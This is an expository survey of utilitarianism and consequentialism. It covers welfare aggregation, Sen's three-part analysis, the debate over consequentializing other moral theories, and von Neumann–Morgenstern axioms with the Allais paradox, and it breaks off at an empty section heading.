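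As Broome explains, prioritarianism is not strictly a form of egalitarianism. The value of Ann's 4 units does not depend on how much Ben has, whereas an egalitarian would compare the two. But for any total, the prioritarian formula gives a higher value to a more equal distribution. Someone who looked only at the worst-off person would also choose Y, because that person gets 4 in Y and nothing in X or Z.

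Prioritarianism is easy to confuse with an older argument for equality. The economists Alfred Marshall and A. C. Pigou argued that an extra pound does more for a poor person than for a rich one, so utilitarians should favour moving wealth from rich to poor. That argument is about money, whereas the figures in Ann's case already measure welfare. Broome thinks it is a bad argument anyway, because it assumes that wealth affects everyone's welfare in the same way. Some people benefit more from wealth than others, as Ben benefits more from a cottage than Ann does, so a utilitarian may have to give them more of it. Francis Edgeworth, another utilitarian economist, recognised and accepted this implication.

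John Rawls objected to adding up welfare across people at all. I can reasonably accept a bad year for the sake of better years later, because I will enjoy them myself. But Ben's 25 units don't compensate Ann for having none. Utilitarians need a reason to treat the two cases alike, and John Harsanyi tried to derive one from expected utility theory.

In Ann's case the total and the average give the same answer, since there are three people whatever she does. But suppose that Ben, once he has the cottage, might have a daughter, Dee, with 2 units of welfare, and that nobody else's welfare would change. Dee would raise the total from 26 to 28 but lower the average from about 8.7 to 7, so average utilitarians would think this a worse outcome. They adopted the average because they wanted to make people better off, not simply to have more people. Broome argues that the average does not achieve this.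 If Dee had 10 units, the average would rise to 9, although nobody would be better off than before.

Holistic consequentialists compare whole outcomes instead of adding up the value of each part, often because they accept Moore's view that a whole may be worth more or less than the sum of its parts. For example, a crime is bad, and so is the pain of punishment, but a world with both may be better than a world with only the crime.

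### Whose welfare counts

If Ann is an egoist, she counts only her own welfare and keeps the cottage, since Z gives her 16 units and the other options give her 0 and 4. Egoists reject all three claims in this group. They do not count everyone's welfare, so they do not treat similar benefits to different people alike. They also rank outcomes differently from one another. If Ben were an egoist, he would put X first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, this makes egoism agent-relative, while utilitarianism is agent-neutral. But a theory on which *everyone* ought to promote Ann's welfare, and nobody else's, would be agent-neutral without being universal.

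An agent-relative theory need not be selfish either. Suppose that Cal is Ann's friend, and that people may give a friend's welfare ten times as much weight when they rank outcomes. For Ann, X is worth 0 + 25 + 10 = 35, Y is worth 4 + 9 + 40 = 53 and Z is worth 16, so she should share. A friend of Ben's making the same choice would have to put X first. An observer with no friends among the three would also put X first, but by simply adding up everyone's welfare. Some consequentialists like this kind of theory because it allows people to be good friends.

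### How much morality requires

Classic utilitarianism requires Ann to give up a cottage worth 16 units to her and end up with nothing. Many people find this too demanding. Portmore shows that the problem arises even without misery to relieve. He imagines a happy world in which scientists could use all of his blood to make a drug that would give 8,000,000,001 other people one extra unit of welfare each. He would die and lose eight billion units, but the total would rise by one, so classic utilitarianism would require him to agree.

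Maximising can also forbid generosity. For example, it rules out giving your last two aspirins to someone whose headache is slightly milder than yours, because total well-being would be higher if you took them yourself.

Satisficing consequentialists require only that an outcome be good enough. If the threshold is a total of 17, Ann may give the cottage away or share it, but she may not keep it. However, she may also do things that help nobody. If she wrecked the kitchen before giving the cottage away, so that Ben got only 16 units, the total would be 0 + 16 + 1 = 17, which is still enough. Ben Bradley raised this objection, and Portmore develops it with the example of someone who neglects his own work to talk seven people out of giving to Oxfam. Pettit adds that it is irrational to settle for enough when the best is just as easy to achieve. His objection applies to wrecking the kitchen,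 but not to sharing the cottage, because the best outcome would leave Ann 4 units worse off than sharing would.

Another way to give Ann more freedom is to change the ranking. Portmore describes a theory based on Scheffler's idea that people may give extra weight to their own interests. An act is permissible unless some alternative both gives other people more welfare and has a higher total when the agent's own welfare counts ten times. Other people get 26 units from X, 13 from Y and none from Z, while the weighted totals are 26, 53 and 160. No option beats another on both counts, so Ann may choose any of the three. Rule consequentialists have a milder remedy. Broome suggests that the best general rule might ask people in rich countries to give away 30% of their wealth, which is far less than one person acting alone would have to give to do the most good.

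Scalar consequentialists say how much better one act is than another, but not which acts are required. They might say that X is better than Y by 9 units and that Y is better than Z by 1. This avoids an odd result of satisficing, which can draw the line between right and wrong at the one-unit gap between Y and Z while ignoring the nine-unit gap between X and Y. Portmore objects that a moral theory ought to tell us which acts are right. A scalar consequentialist would answer that someone who knows how much better each option is has nothing more to find out.

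### Sen's three parts

The economist Amartya Sen wanted to criticise utilitarianism without disputing consequentialism, so he separated the two in *Utilitarianism and Welfarism* (Sen, 1979). He and Bernard Williams later grouped utilitarianism's claims into only three. Welfarism is the claim that the goodness of an outcome depends only on the welfare of the individuals in it. Sum-ranking is the claim that we compare outcomes by adding up that welfare. Consequentialism is the claim that we should choose acts by the goodness of their outcomes.

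Sen and Williams (1982), in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, show how these parts together discard information. A full description of what happens if Ben gets the cottage would mention Ann's promise to her aunt, Ben's plans for the garden and Cal's disappointment. A welfarist keeps only the numbers 0, 25 and 1. Sum-ranking adds them to get 26, from which nobody could tell who got what. A consequentialist then judges the act by that total alone. Sen and Williams complain that people matter no more in this calculation than individual petrol tanks do in an analysis of national petrol consumption. They know that Ben's plans affect the total through his welfare, but they object that the plans count for nothing else.

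The division makes it easy to see where Ann's advisers disagree with utilitarianism. The prioritarian rejects sum-ranking, as does anyone who looks only at the worst off. The pluralist who counts broken promises rejects welfarism, and the defender of a side constraint rejects consequentialism. But Sen's three parts leave open several questions that the longer list settles, such as whether pleasure is the only element of welfare. *Taking Utilitarianism Seriously* (Woodard, 2019) broadly follows Sen's division and treats utilitarianism as a family of views that includes rule and motive versions.

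*Types of Utilitarianism* divides utilitarianism differently, into four shared elements: consequentialism, welfarism, impartiality and aggregation. Hedonism and the total view are additional claims that only classical utilitarians accept. Its companion chapter, *Near Utilitarian Alternatives*, describes views that depart from utilitarianism by valuing other things or weighing people's interests differently, and says that they have "broadly similar practical implications". In Ann's case a single departure is enough to change the answer, but the example is artificial, with only three people and three options.

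### Which theories count as consequentialist

Philosophers agree that classic utilitarianism is agent-neutral, but they disagree about whether a theory has to be agent-neutral to count as consequentialist. For example, they disagree about whether Ann is a consequentialist if she gives extra weight to her own promises, or to her friend Cal, and then brings about the outcome that ranks highest by that weighting.

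Pettit thinks that consequentialism excludes agent-relative goals, which give different people different aims. In his view, consequentialism began as a generalisation of utilitarianism, in which other values joined or replaced happiness, and happiness is a neutral value. On his account, the theory gives everyone the same aim. McNaughton and Rawling likewise describe a single aim that all agents share, which is that the world go as well as possible. Pettit also thinks that excluding agent-relative goals draws a sharper contrast with rival theories. Someone who says that we should show respect ourselves, instead of increasing the amount of respect in the world, is in effect telling each of us to promote *our own* showing of respect. If agent-relative goals were allowed, this person would count as a consequentialist too.

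Sinnott-Armstrong reports the argument for a broader definition of consequentialism. According to this argument, judging acts only by their consequences and ranking those consequences neutrally are independent claims, so a definition that requires both conflates them and obscures what utilitarians have in common with egoists. Hammerton, in *Relativized Rankings*, agrees that a consequentialist theory can in principle contain any ranking of outcomes. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological ethics*, philosophers traditionally distinguished consequentialism from deontology by whether goodness alone determines rightness, while more recent writers have distinguished them by whether the theory is agent-neutral.

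In *The definition of consequentialism*, Horta, O'Brien and Teran (2022) surveyed specialists on six definitions from the philosophical literature. The most popular one required rightness to depend on the value of outcomes, but did not require maximising or agent-neutrality. This is good evidence that specialists use the word in the broader sense, but it does not make agent-relative theories any more plausible. The definition does affect whether an objection applies to all consequentialists or only some. The example of the cousins' promises, for instance, is a problem only for those who rank outcomes neutrally.

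A definition can also be too broad. If consequentialism is just the claim that rightness depends only on consequences, it includes the theory that an act is right if it increases the number of goats in Texas. Sinnott-Armstrong accepts this theory as consequentialist, since one absurd version does not discredit the others. He suggests that anyone who wants to exclude it can require rightness to depend on how *good* the consequences are. This rules out the view that we have a duty to produce extra goats even though they would make the world no better, but it still allows the view that goats are the only good thing.

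### Whether utilitarians must be consequentialists

Nobody defends either goat theory, but the difference between them matters for utilitarianism. Someone could believe that we must maximise welfare without believing that this makes the world as good as possible. In *Non-Consequentialist Utilitarianism*, Eyal (2014) argues that such a person is a utilitarian but not a consequentialist. If Eyal is right, the textbooks are wrong to present utilitarianism as a kind of consequentialism, and Williams was wrong to call it consequentialist by definition.

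Eyal starts from two standard definitions. For utilitarians, an act is right if and only if it maximises total welfare. For consequentialists, an act is right if and only if it maximises good consequences. The two definitions coincide if the outcome with the most welfare is always the best outcome, but that doesn't follow from either definition.

He illustrates the gap with a judge who has to decide whether to punish an assassin. The assassin is now quadriplegic and could not kill again. The public believes she is innocent, so punishing her would not deter or console anyone and would only make her suffer. The judge still thinks the world would be better if she got what she deserved, despite her suffering. But he also believes, perhaps out of compassion, that he must always maximise welfare, so he lets her go. He thinks this is the right thing to do even though he thinks it leads to a worse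 outcome.

Ann could be in the same position. If she believes that a broken promise makes an outcome worse by 10 units, she will rank Y above X, by 17 to 16. She could still think she ought to give the cottage to Ben, because X has the most welfare and her duty is to maximise welfare.

This is a strange combination of beliefs, and Eyal does not defend it. He claims only that the beliefs are consistent. The judge can even accept that desert gives him some reason to punish, as long as that reason is never strong enough to override his duty to maximise welfare. Someone might hold such a view because they think we owe it to one another to maximise welfare, either because we would have agreed to do so in a fair contract or because equal respect requires it. Both arguments can be made without mentioning how good the resulting state of the world is.

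Utilitarianism includes a theory of the good. Parfit described it as consequentialism plus the claim that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of benefits minus burdens. Sen's division also includes a theory of the good, because one of its three parts is welfarism, the view that the goodness of an outcome depends only on welfare. The judge thinks it is good in itself for people to get what they deserve, so he rejects welfarism and is not a utilitarian in Sen's sense, even if his verdicts closely resemble a utilitarian's.

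Eyal answers that the classic utilitarians did not define their view this way. Hutcheson, Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick all connected right action with happiness and, in their definitions, said nothing further about the best state of the world. Eyal thinks it better to keep the definition short and argue separately that welfare is the only good. But the historical evidence is mixed, because Mill claimed in 1838 that pleasure and pain are the sole measure of consequences, which is a theory of the good. Eyal quotes this claim in a footnote and allows that the classic authors may have meant more than they put in their definitions.

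One could also save the textbook claim by loosening the definition of consequentialism to cover any theory on which we must maximise some kind of consequence, good or not. Total welfare is a kind of consequence, so utilitarianism would then qualify, but so would the duty to produce worthless goats. Eyal accepts that utilitarianism would meet this definition, but he denies that this is what people mean by "consequentialism".

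Two people can agree about which acts are right and disagree about why. Portmore imagines a believer who thinks that God forbids exactly those acts that fail to maximise the good. She approves of the same acts as a consequentialist, but she thinks they are right because God does not forbid them, so Portmore does not count her as a consequentialist. Will Kymlicka used a similar distinction to argue that Bentham and Harsanyi were not really consequentialists. On his reading, they wanted to treat people fairly by giving everyone's interests equal weight, and the greatest total welfare was a by-product. Eyal points out that, by the same standard, they would not be utilitarians either, since they would not think acts are right *because* they maximise welfare.

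So Eyal's logical point is sound, though whether the judge counts as a utilitarian depends on the definition. The point matters most for arguments that move from one theory to the other. Eyal accuses Sinnott-Armstrong of assuming that any argument for utilitarianism is automatically an argument for consequentialism, and cites his use of Sidgwick. The charge does not fit that example well, because one of Sidgwick's premises, as Sinnott-Armstrong reports it, is that we ought to aim at the good generally and not at any particular part of it. Sidgwick had therefore assumed a duty to promote the good before he said anything about welfare. Someone who starts from compassion or a fair contract has no such premise, and would need a separate argument that the outcome with the most welfare is also the best one.

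## Whether every moral theory can be restated as maximising something

Ann could refuse to break her promise, even to prevent two other broken promises, if she gave her own promises extra weight in a ranking of outcomes that applied only to her. Several philosophers have argued that the same device works for every moral theory worth taking seriously. They *consequentialise* a theory that does not look consequentialist by finding a ranking of outcomes such that anyone who always brings about the highest-ranked outcome does what the theory requires. If they can always find one, Kant's ethics can be restated as maximising something, as Bentham's can.

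In *Going Algorithmic*, Baumann traces the method to the philosopher James Dreier, who proposed taking whatever features of an act a theory treats as morally relevant and counting them among the act's consequences, as the pluralist did with Ann's broken promise. Dreier later claimed that every plausible moral view has a consequentialist counterpart that agrees with it about the moral status of every act. He called this the extensional equivalence thesis, because a theory's "extension" is the set of its verdicts. The thesis allows a different ranking for each theory, so it does not imply that any single version of consequentialism agrees with all the other theories.

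The most general form of the procedure starts from a theory's verdicts about which of the acts open to an agent are permitted. It ranks the outcome of every permitted act above the outcome of every forbidden one. The restated theory then requires the agent to bring about an outcome that no alternative outranks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* calls this the Footian Procedure, after Philippa Foot.

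To restate every moral theory as maximising something, we have to count an act as part of its own outcome, as Pettit's broad definition of consequences does. Dreier calls the fact that I have lied a "constitutive consequence" of my lying.

### A ban on lying in three rankings

Nora works in an office with Omar and Pia. She accepts a moral theory that forbids every lie, whatever the results, and permits everything else.

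The first attempt is an agent-neutral ranking that orders outcomes only by how few lies they contain, whoever tells them. It captures the idea that lying is wrong apart from its further effects and that no other benefit can make up for it, so Nora may not lie to win a contract, however large. But the ranking fails in the same way as the pluralist's did with the cousins' promises. If one lie by Nora would stop Omar and Pia from telling one each, the ranking requires her to lie, which the ban forbids.

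Changing the weights does not help. If Nora's lie counts for more than two lies by other people, then Omar ought to lie whenever this would stop Nora from lying, which the ban also forbids. Emet (2010), in *Agent-Relative Restrictions and Agent-Relative Value*, considers making each violation infinitely bad, using the example of killing. Two lies, or even a million, would then be no worse than one, so Nora would be free to lie or not.

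The second attempt gives each person a separate ranking, which counts only that person's lies. Nora's ranking places the outcome in which Omar and Pia lie above the one in which she does, while Omar's places any outcome in which he lies below those in which he doesn't. This captures what the first ranking could not, that the ban gives each person the aim of not lying *themselves*. Consequentialisers say that the outcome in which Nora keeps quiet is better relative to her, but they don't mean that it is better *for* her, since she might lose her job over it.

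A ranking relative to the agent still conflicts with the ban in one case. Suppose Nora knows that she will tell two lies on Friday to cover up a mistake, unless she tells a smaller one on Monday. Her ranking places one lie of her own above two, so it requires the lie on Monday, which the ban forbids. The third attempt therefore makes the ranking relative to the time as well as the agent. On Monday it depends only on the lies Nora tells that day, and by Friday it depends only on Friday's. Strictly, it should change from moment to moment. The time-relative ranking recovers the demand that she not lie *now*, even to reduce her own lying later.

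| What the ranking counts | A lie to win a contract | One lie to stop two by other people | One lie to stop two of her own later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's lies | Forbidden | Required | Required |
| Nora's lies | Forbidden | Forbidden | Required |
| Nora's lies now | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The last row matches the ban whenever Nora has some way to avoid lying, but its values would be strange for anyone to hold. On Monday, one lie told that day is worse than any number told on Friday, and by Friday the order has reversed. In *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, S. Andrew Schroeder quotes Woodard's remark that such claims, taken by themselves, would be "very hard to believe".

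### Why philosophers restate theories this way

Defenders of common-sense morality who deny consequentialism seem to be saying that we should sometimes do less good than we could. Dreier (1993), in *Structures of normative theories*, tries to relieve them of this embarrassment by replying that they maximise the good too, but have an agent-centred understanding of it. He argues that the contrast between agent-centred and agent-neutral theories matters more than the one between consequentialist and non-consequentialist theories. Jennie Louise similarly concluded in 2004 that since everyone is now under "the consequentialist umbrella", the remaining question is whether value is neutral or relative.

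Portmore instead wanted to keep utilitarianism's consequentialism, which he thinks attracts people, and replace the verdicts that he thinks put them off, such as permission to kill an innocent person for a slightly larger total of happiness. In *Consequentializing moral theories* (2007), he argued that any plausible non-consequentialist theory can be consequentialised, which would let a consequentialist adopt that theory's verdicts.

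The Stanford Encyclopedia entry distinguishes three projects. *Earnest* consequentialisers, such as Portmore, want to find a better moral theory and believe the result. *Notational* consequentialisers, among whom the entry places Dreier and Louise, think that a theory and its restatement are the same view in different words, just as 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature. *Pragmatic* consequentialisers restate a theory because the new form is useful. For example, Seth Lazar holds a deontological theory and restates it so he can use decision theory to work out its verdicts when people are unsure of the facts.

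Notational and pragmatic consequentialisers need the restated theory to give exactly the same verdicts as the original. Earnest ones can tolerate a few differences, because they revise the verdicts and the ranking of outcomes together until they fit. Suppose a theory requires me to turn my daughter in to the police, but I think I ought to prefer the outcome in which I don't. An earnest consequentialiser has to give up one of these judgements, possibly the verdict that I must turn her in.

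Schroeder points out that the earnest and notational projects are incompatible. Portmore thinks a restated ban on lying could be more attractive than the original. But if Dreier is right, the two are the same theory, so neither can be more attractive than the other.

### Brown's three conditions

Campbell Brown's *Consequentialize This* (2011) argues that some moral theories cannot be restated as maximising something. To make restatement as easy as possible, Brown requires only that consequentialism be some version of the slogan "Maximize the good", and he lets consequentialisers define "the good" as the thing that ought to be maximised. Even with this definition, the slogan could be false. Brown compares it to the eighteenth-century theory that burning bodies release a substance called phlogiston. Chemists could define phlogiston as the thing released in burning and still be wrong, because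 nothing is released. Similarly, there may be no single thing that ought to be maximised.

In Brown's model, an agent *i* chooses from a finite set *A* of possible worlds. Each world is the complete outcome of one of her available acts. A moral theory picks out the worlds in *A* that she may choose, which Brown writes as Rᵢ(A). A theory of the good ranks all possible worlds, and the ranking must be complete and transitive, like the preferences of decision theory. Brown calls a moral theory consequentialist if there is exactly one ranking such that, for every agent and every set of options, the permitted worlds are those at the top. He proves that a theory meets this definition if and only if it satisfies three conditions:

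- Agent neutrality: Rᵢ(A) = Rⱼ(A). Two people with the same options may choose the same ones.
- No moral dilemmas: Rᵢ(A) is never empty. There is always something the agent may do.
- Dominance: if *x* and *y* both belong to *A* and to *B*, and Rᵢ(A) includes *x* but not *y*, then Rᵢ(B) does not include *y*. Once *y* has been wrong in a choice where *x* was right, *y* is wrong whenever *x* is available.

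The proof ranks world *x* at least as good as world *y* if the agent may choose *x* when those are her only options. Since there are no dilemmas, she may choose at least one from every pair, so the ranking is complete. It also cannot be circular. Suppose she may choose only *x* from *x* and *y*, only *y* from *y* and *z*, and only *z* from *z* and *x*. If she has all three options, dominance rules out *y* because *x* is available, *z* because *y* is, and *x* because *z* is. That leaves her no permissible option, which would be a dilemma. Agent neutrality means the same ranking works for every other agent.

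Each condition excludes a familiar kind of theory. The ban on lying violates agent neutrality. Suppose that only Nora lies in one world and only Omar lies in another. If Nora has to choose between them, the ban allows her to choose only the world in which Omar lies, whereas it would allow Omar to choose only the one in which Nora lies.

An absolute ban on breaking promises creates dilemmas. Suikkanen's *Consequentializing Moral Dilemmas* gives the example of David, who has forgetfully promised to call both his wife and a friend at exactly five o'clock. Whether he calls his wife, his friend or nobody, he breaks a promise, so all three options are wrong.

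Satisficing violates dominance. Brown's example is a theory that permits any outcome with at least 80% as much welfare as every alternative. If the available totals are 120, 100 and 80, the threshold is 96, so the agent may choose 120 or 100 but not 80. If the 120 is replaced with 60, the threshold falls to 80, and she may choose 100 or 80. The outcome with 80 is wrong in the first case and permissible in the second, although 100 is available in both, and no fixed ranking can give both verdicts. Brown thinks the theory based on Scheffler's idea, which left Ann free to do anything she liked with the cottage, violates dominance too.

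Consequentialisers can answer by allowing more kinds of ranking. They might rank pairs of a world and a person, so that "this world, with Nora as the agent" can rank differently from "this world, with Omar as the agent". Brown replies that the theory would then maximise too many rankings. Nora never chooses between one of her pairs and one of Omar's, so we could move all of Omar's pairs up or down relative to hers without changing any verdict. He makes the same objection to rankings that vary with the available options, which would otherwise accommodate satisficing.

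This reply depends on his demand for exactly one ranking. He accepts that agent-relative theories are coherent, and denies only that they give everyone the same thing to maximise. Someone willing to say that each person has something different to maximise can accept his whole proof.

Moral dilemmas, in which every option is wrong, are harder to accommodate, because a ranking of finitely many options normally has something at the top. Dreier answers that theories with dilemmas are implausible, so his thesis does not cover them. Martin Peterson instead proposes a circular ranking, in which A outranks B, B outranks C and C outranks A. Every option is then wrong because another outranks it. Brown, however, would not count this as a ranking of how good things are.

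Suikkanen describes five ways to build dilemmas into consequentialism and finds a similar difficulty with all of them. One way is to say that two values are incomparable and that incomparable options are all wrong. If keeping promises and avoiding harm are incomparable, then you face a dilemma when you must either break a promise or cause a friend considerable pain. But the same two values conflict if you have promised to meet a friend at a café and a demon tells you that she will suffer twenty years of excruciating pain if you do, and hardly anyone would call that a dilemma. A consequentialiser could say that the values are incomparable only within a certain range, but the only apparent reason for choosing that range is that it gives the desired verdicts.

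Brown thinks his result is good news for consequentialism, because a theory that rules nothing out would have no content. He also offers defenders of common sense another way to avoid embarrassment. They can deny that the good, in his sense of the word, exists, instead of admitting that we should sometimes fail to maximise it.

### Why the same verdicts can rest on different reasons

Schroeder grants the equivalence thesis for the sake of argument and asks what would follow. A moral theory includes an explanation of *why* acts are right or wrong, as well as verdicts about which ones are. A Kantian might object to Nora's lie because it fails to respect the person she deceives. A contractualist, who bases morality on principles that people could agree to, might object because it breaks such a principle. If they instead explained the lie's wrongness by its low place in a ranking, they would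 keep their verdicts but might lose what attracted them to their theories.

Dreier denies that this loses anything important. Rawls thought equality helps to make acts right without making outcomes good. Someone else might think equality makes outcomes good and *therefore* helps to make acts right. Dreier thinks the two would soon realise they had no real disagreement, because equality plays the same part in both theories. He suspects that our idea of a good outcome has too little content of its own to be separated from our idea of what we should choose.

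Schroeder answers with a theory described by Nozick, in which we must maximise the happiness of all living beings but never use or sacrifice human beings for the benefit of others. Happiness comes in degrees, and one creature's gain can outweigh another's loss, whereas the constraint only divides acts into permitted and forbidden. Someone who believes this theory therefore has a good reason to call happiness "good" and to describe the constraint in other terms. Dreier would need an argument that this distinction is unreal, and he offers his own view only as a "hunch".

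Emet objects to what the restated theory implies about our attitudes. If one outcome is worse than another relative to me, I should presumably disfavour it more. So Nora should mind one lie of her own more than two, or even fifty, by other people. Emet finds this self-centred, and points out that we don't treat good deeds the same way. If Jane could help John slightly better than I could, I would be a "glory-monger" to insist on doing it myself. He thinks a constraint is more plausible when it rests on something about the victim, such as her dignity, than when it rests on the agent's concern to avoid personal wrongdoing.

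According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, earnest consequentialisers reply that we have a special responsibility for our own actions, and that this is a reason for Nora to care more about her own lies, not just a device for getting the right verdict. They can also agree that the explanation begins with the victim. Nora owes respect to the person she might deceive, so she ought to prefer not to deceive her, and that is why the lie is wrong. A Kantian would leave out the preference and say that the lie is wrong because it is disrespectful. The reply shows that a consequentialist can care about the victim, but not why we need the preference to explain the wrong. Critics such as Ross thought the explanation ran the other way, with broken promises being bad because it is wrong to break them.

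Pragmatic consequentialisers avoid this dispute because they admit that their restatements may hide a theory's reasons. But Schroeder warns that a model with a consequentialist structure can still influence what its users notice. Some users have asked how a deontologist should rank an act that is equally likely to fulfil a duty or be morally neutral. A Kantian who judges an act by the principle behind it may think no such acts exist, because the agent already has that principle, whatever happens next.

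Schroeder's practical example comes from health economics. Cost-effectiveness studies often add up disability-adjusted life years, a measure of health lost to illness and early death. Users can give some people more weight than others, so they can take account of how health is distributed. But in 1996 Christopher Murray proposed adjusting the measure only where there was a consensus on the values involved. He found plenty of evidence that people cared about distribution, but left it out because the evidence conflicted. Schroeder thinks that simple addition gets used in such cases because it is the default, and that officials then rely on the results without realising what is missing.

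Schroeder finds a similar problem in a system of moral logic by Paul McNamara, which puts all acts in a single order. Suppose a doctor secretly vaccinates children against their parents' wishes. Many deontologists would call this wrong even though it has a better result than the permissible alternatives. In a single order, it has to come below every permissible act, perhaps next to giving slightly too little to charity, which is wrong for a different reason. He thinks economists and logicians can keep using these models, which have clear benefits, but should deliberately look for what the models make hard to see.

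### Constraints from a ranking that everyone shares

Nathan Robert Howard, in *Consequentialism and the Agent’s Point of View*, argues that we can have constraints without agent-relative value. The standard argument against this uses a case by Mark Schroeder, in which Hans, Franz and Jens must each decide whether to kill one person to stop the other two from killing. Let H be the outcome in which only Hans kills, H&F the one in which Hans and Franz both do, and so on. For a shared ranking to forbid Hans from killing, J&F must be better than H. An extra killing makes things worse, so H is better than H&F, and J&F is therefore better than H&F. But by the same reasoning about Jens, H&F is better than J, and J is better than J&F. H&F is then also better than J&F, which is a contradiction.

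Howard avoids the contradiction by changing what the agents rank. Some consequentialists judge an act by the results the agent expects, and an agent can think of one event in two ways. In his example, Lois Lane needs someone to save the world and can make one phone call, but she doesn't know that Clark Kent is Superman. She assigns a value of 10 to being rescued by Superman and 1 to being rescued by Clark, and thinks whoever she calls is 99% likely to be the one who comes. Calling Superman has an expected value of 9.9 + 0.01 = 9.91, while calling Clark has 0.1 + 0.99 = 1.09. On this view she should call Superman, even though the same man will come either way.

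Howard applies this to the difference between "Hans kills" and "I kill". Only Hans can think of his own killing in the second way, so that first-person outcome is among his options and nobody else's. Hans therefore chooses between "I kill" and J&F, Franz between "I kill" and H&J, and Jens between "I kill" and H&F. A single ranking can put the three double killings level and all three first-person killings below them. Everyone can use this ranking, and under it none of the three may kill. The contradiction disappears because H is no longer one of Hans's options.

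An odd consequence is that Hans's killing is worse when he thinks of it as his own than when a bystander thinks of it as Hans's. Howard compares this to two paintings of the same landscape, one beautiful and one ugly. He also admits that the extra badness vanishes for someone making public policy, for whom every killing is somebody else's. But he thinks anyone who believes in constraints has to give special importance to the first-person perspective, so the oddity is not peculiar to his theory.

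One advantage of Howard's view is that "best" keeps its ordinary meaning. Agent-relative consequentialists have to explain what "better relative to Hans" means, and Mark Schroeder argues that we have no grasp of this idea before we start theorising. Portmore and others reply that it concerns what Hans has most reason to prefer. Dreier points out that it is quite reasonable for me to prefer my children's safety to your children's, and for you to prefer the reverse. Howard does not need this reply, because he makes the outcomes agent-relative and keeps their value agent-neutral.

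Howard also thinks that this answers Brown, who assumed that different people could face exactly the same options. Brown himself conceded that if no two people could ever choose between the same worlds, agent neutrality "would have no bite". Howard's theory passes the test in much this way, because each person's worst outcomes belong to that person alone. He starts from the constraint and works out what a neutral ranking must look like to match it, without arguing independently that first-person killings are worse. His argument shows that constraints and neutral value are consistent, but it gives no new reason to believe that killing one person to save five is wrong.

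### What "it maximises something" leaves open

The equivalence thesis is easy to prove for any theory that always permits something, if we have enough freedom in choosing a ranking. For each agent, time and set of options, we assign 1 to every permitted outcome and 0 to every forbidden one, and the agent is then required to maximise that number. This works for the ban on lying, for satisficing, and equally well for the theory that Nora should always do what her uncle tells her. In that case she maximises a number that is 1 when she obeys him and 0 when she doesn't, but we learn nothing more about her ethics than we already knew from her obedience.

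We can also restate consequentialist theories in the language of other moral theories. Portmore suggests that we could "Kantianize" utilitarianism by saying that we treat humanity as an end in itself exactly when we maximise total utility. Benjamin Sachs proposes turning a consequentialist theory into a list of commandments, one for each of its verdicts. Shelly Kagan had dismissed a similar list as a shopping list, and it would certainly be a poor explanation of why anything is right. But if we call the ban on lying consequentialist because it can be restated as maximising something, then by the same reasoning we should call utilitarianism deontological, since it can be restated as a list of commandments.

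To understand a theory's ethics, we need to know what its ranking may depend on. A classic utilitarian uses the same ranking for every agent, at every time and whatever the alternatives are, and this ranking depends only on welfare. Each of these restrictions rules out theories that people hold. The ranking for the ban on lying changes with the agent and the time, and does not depend on welfare. Nora and the utilitarian can both say that they are maximising and still disagree about whether she should tell one lie to prevent two. Similar questions arise in decision theory, about how finely we may describe outcomes, and in machine learning, about what a reward may depend on.

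## What expected-utility choice assumes about consequences

Decision theorists also describe agents as maximising a number, but they begin with conditions on an agent's preferences rather than a list of permitted acts. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences between gambles meet four conditions chooses as if she were maximising expected utility. None of the conditions mentions welfare, duty or moral goodness, but they involve an assumption about consequences. How much that assumption rules out depends on what we count as part of an outcome.

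### The axioms and the theorem

The first two conditions, or *axioms*, are completeness and transitivity. The other two are about *lotteries*, which are options that lead to different outcomes with known probabilities.

- Continuity: if the agent ranks B between A and C, there is some lottery between A and C that she finds exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if she finds B at least as good as A, then replacing A with B as a prize in a lottery never makes the lottery worse in her eyes, whatever the other prizes are.

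Continuity means that no outcome is so bad that she would refuse every gamble that might lead to it, however small the chance. Many people say they would never risk their lives for $10, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that they would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill.

According to the theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if we can assign a number to each outcome so that she prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. We can find these numbers as we did for the traveller's three cities. If the best outcome has a utility of 1 and the worst 0, a third outcome has a utility of 0.8 when she is indifferent between it and a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 20 per cent chance of the worst.

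Suppose a lottery gives her either this third outcome or the worst one, with equal probability. Independence lets us replace the third outcome with the gamble she finds equally good, so the whole lottery is worth as much to her as a 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 chance of the best outcome. Its expected utility is also 0.4. We can convert any lottery into a chance of the best outcome this way, and she prefers whichever lottery converts into the higher chance. The conversion assumes that she cares about the overall probabilities and not about how many draws settle the result. Someone who enjoys suspense might not meet this condition.

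The preferences can be about anything. A selfish man's three outcomes, from best to worst, might be a month's holiday, a fortnight's holiday and no holiday. A malicious man's might be that his rival loses her job, loses her bonus or wins a promotion. A dutiful woman's might be that she keeps both of her promises, only the more important one or neither. If each is indifferent between the middle outcome and an 80 per cent chance of the best one, with the worst otherwise, all three people have utilities of 1, 0.8 and 0. These numbers summarise what they prefer, so it would be circular to explain their choices by saying they were seeking utility.

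### The case against independence

Critics of the theory have mostly attacked independence. In the early 1950s the French economist Maurice Allais described two choices in which many people violate it. In one version, someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| B | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
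| C | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| D | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer B to A because they do not want to risk getting nothing when they could have $2,400 for certain. They also prefer C to D, because they will probably get nothing in either case and might as well try for the larger prize. No utilities can represent both preferences. A and B differ only on the first 34 tickets, so preferring B means that 0.34 × u($2,400) is greater than 0.33 × u($2,500) + 0.01 × u($0), where u stands for utility. C and D differ in the same way on the same tickets, so preferring C means that 0.34 × u($2,400) is less than that sum.

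People with these preferences often stand by them after someone explains the conflict. Defenders of expected utility therefore need an argument for independence, and the best-known one appeals to consequences.

### Acts as lists of consequences

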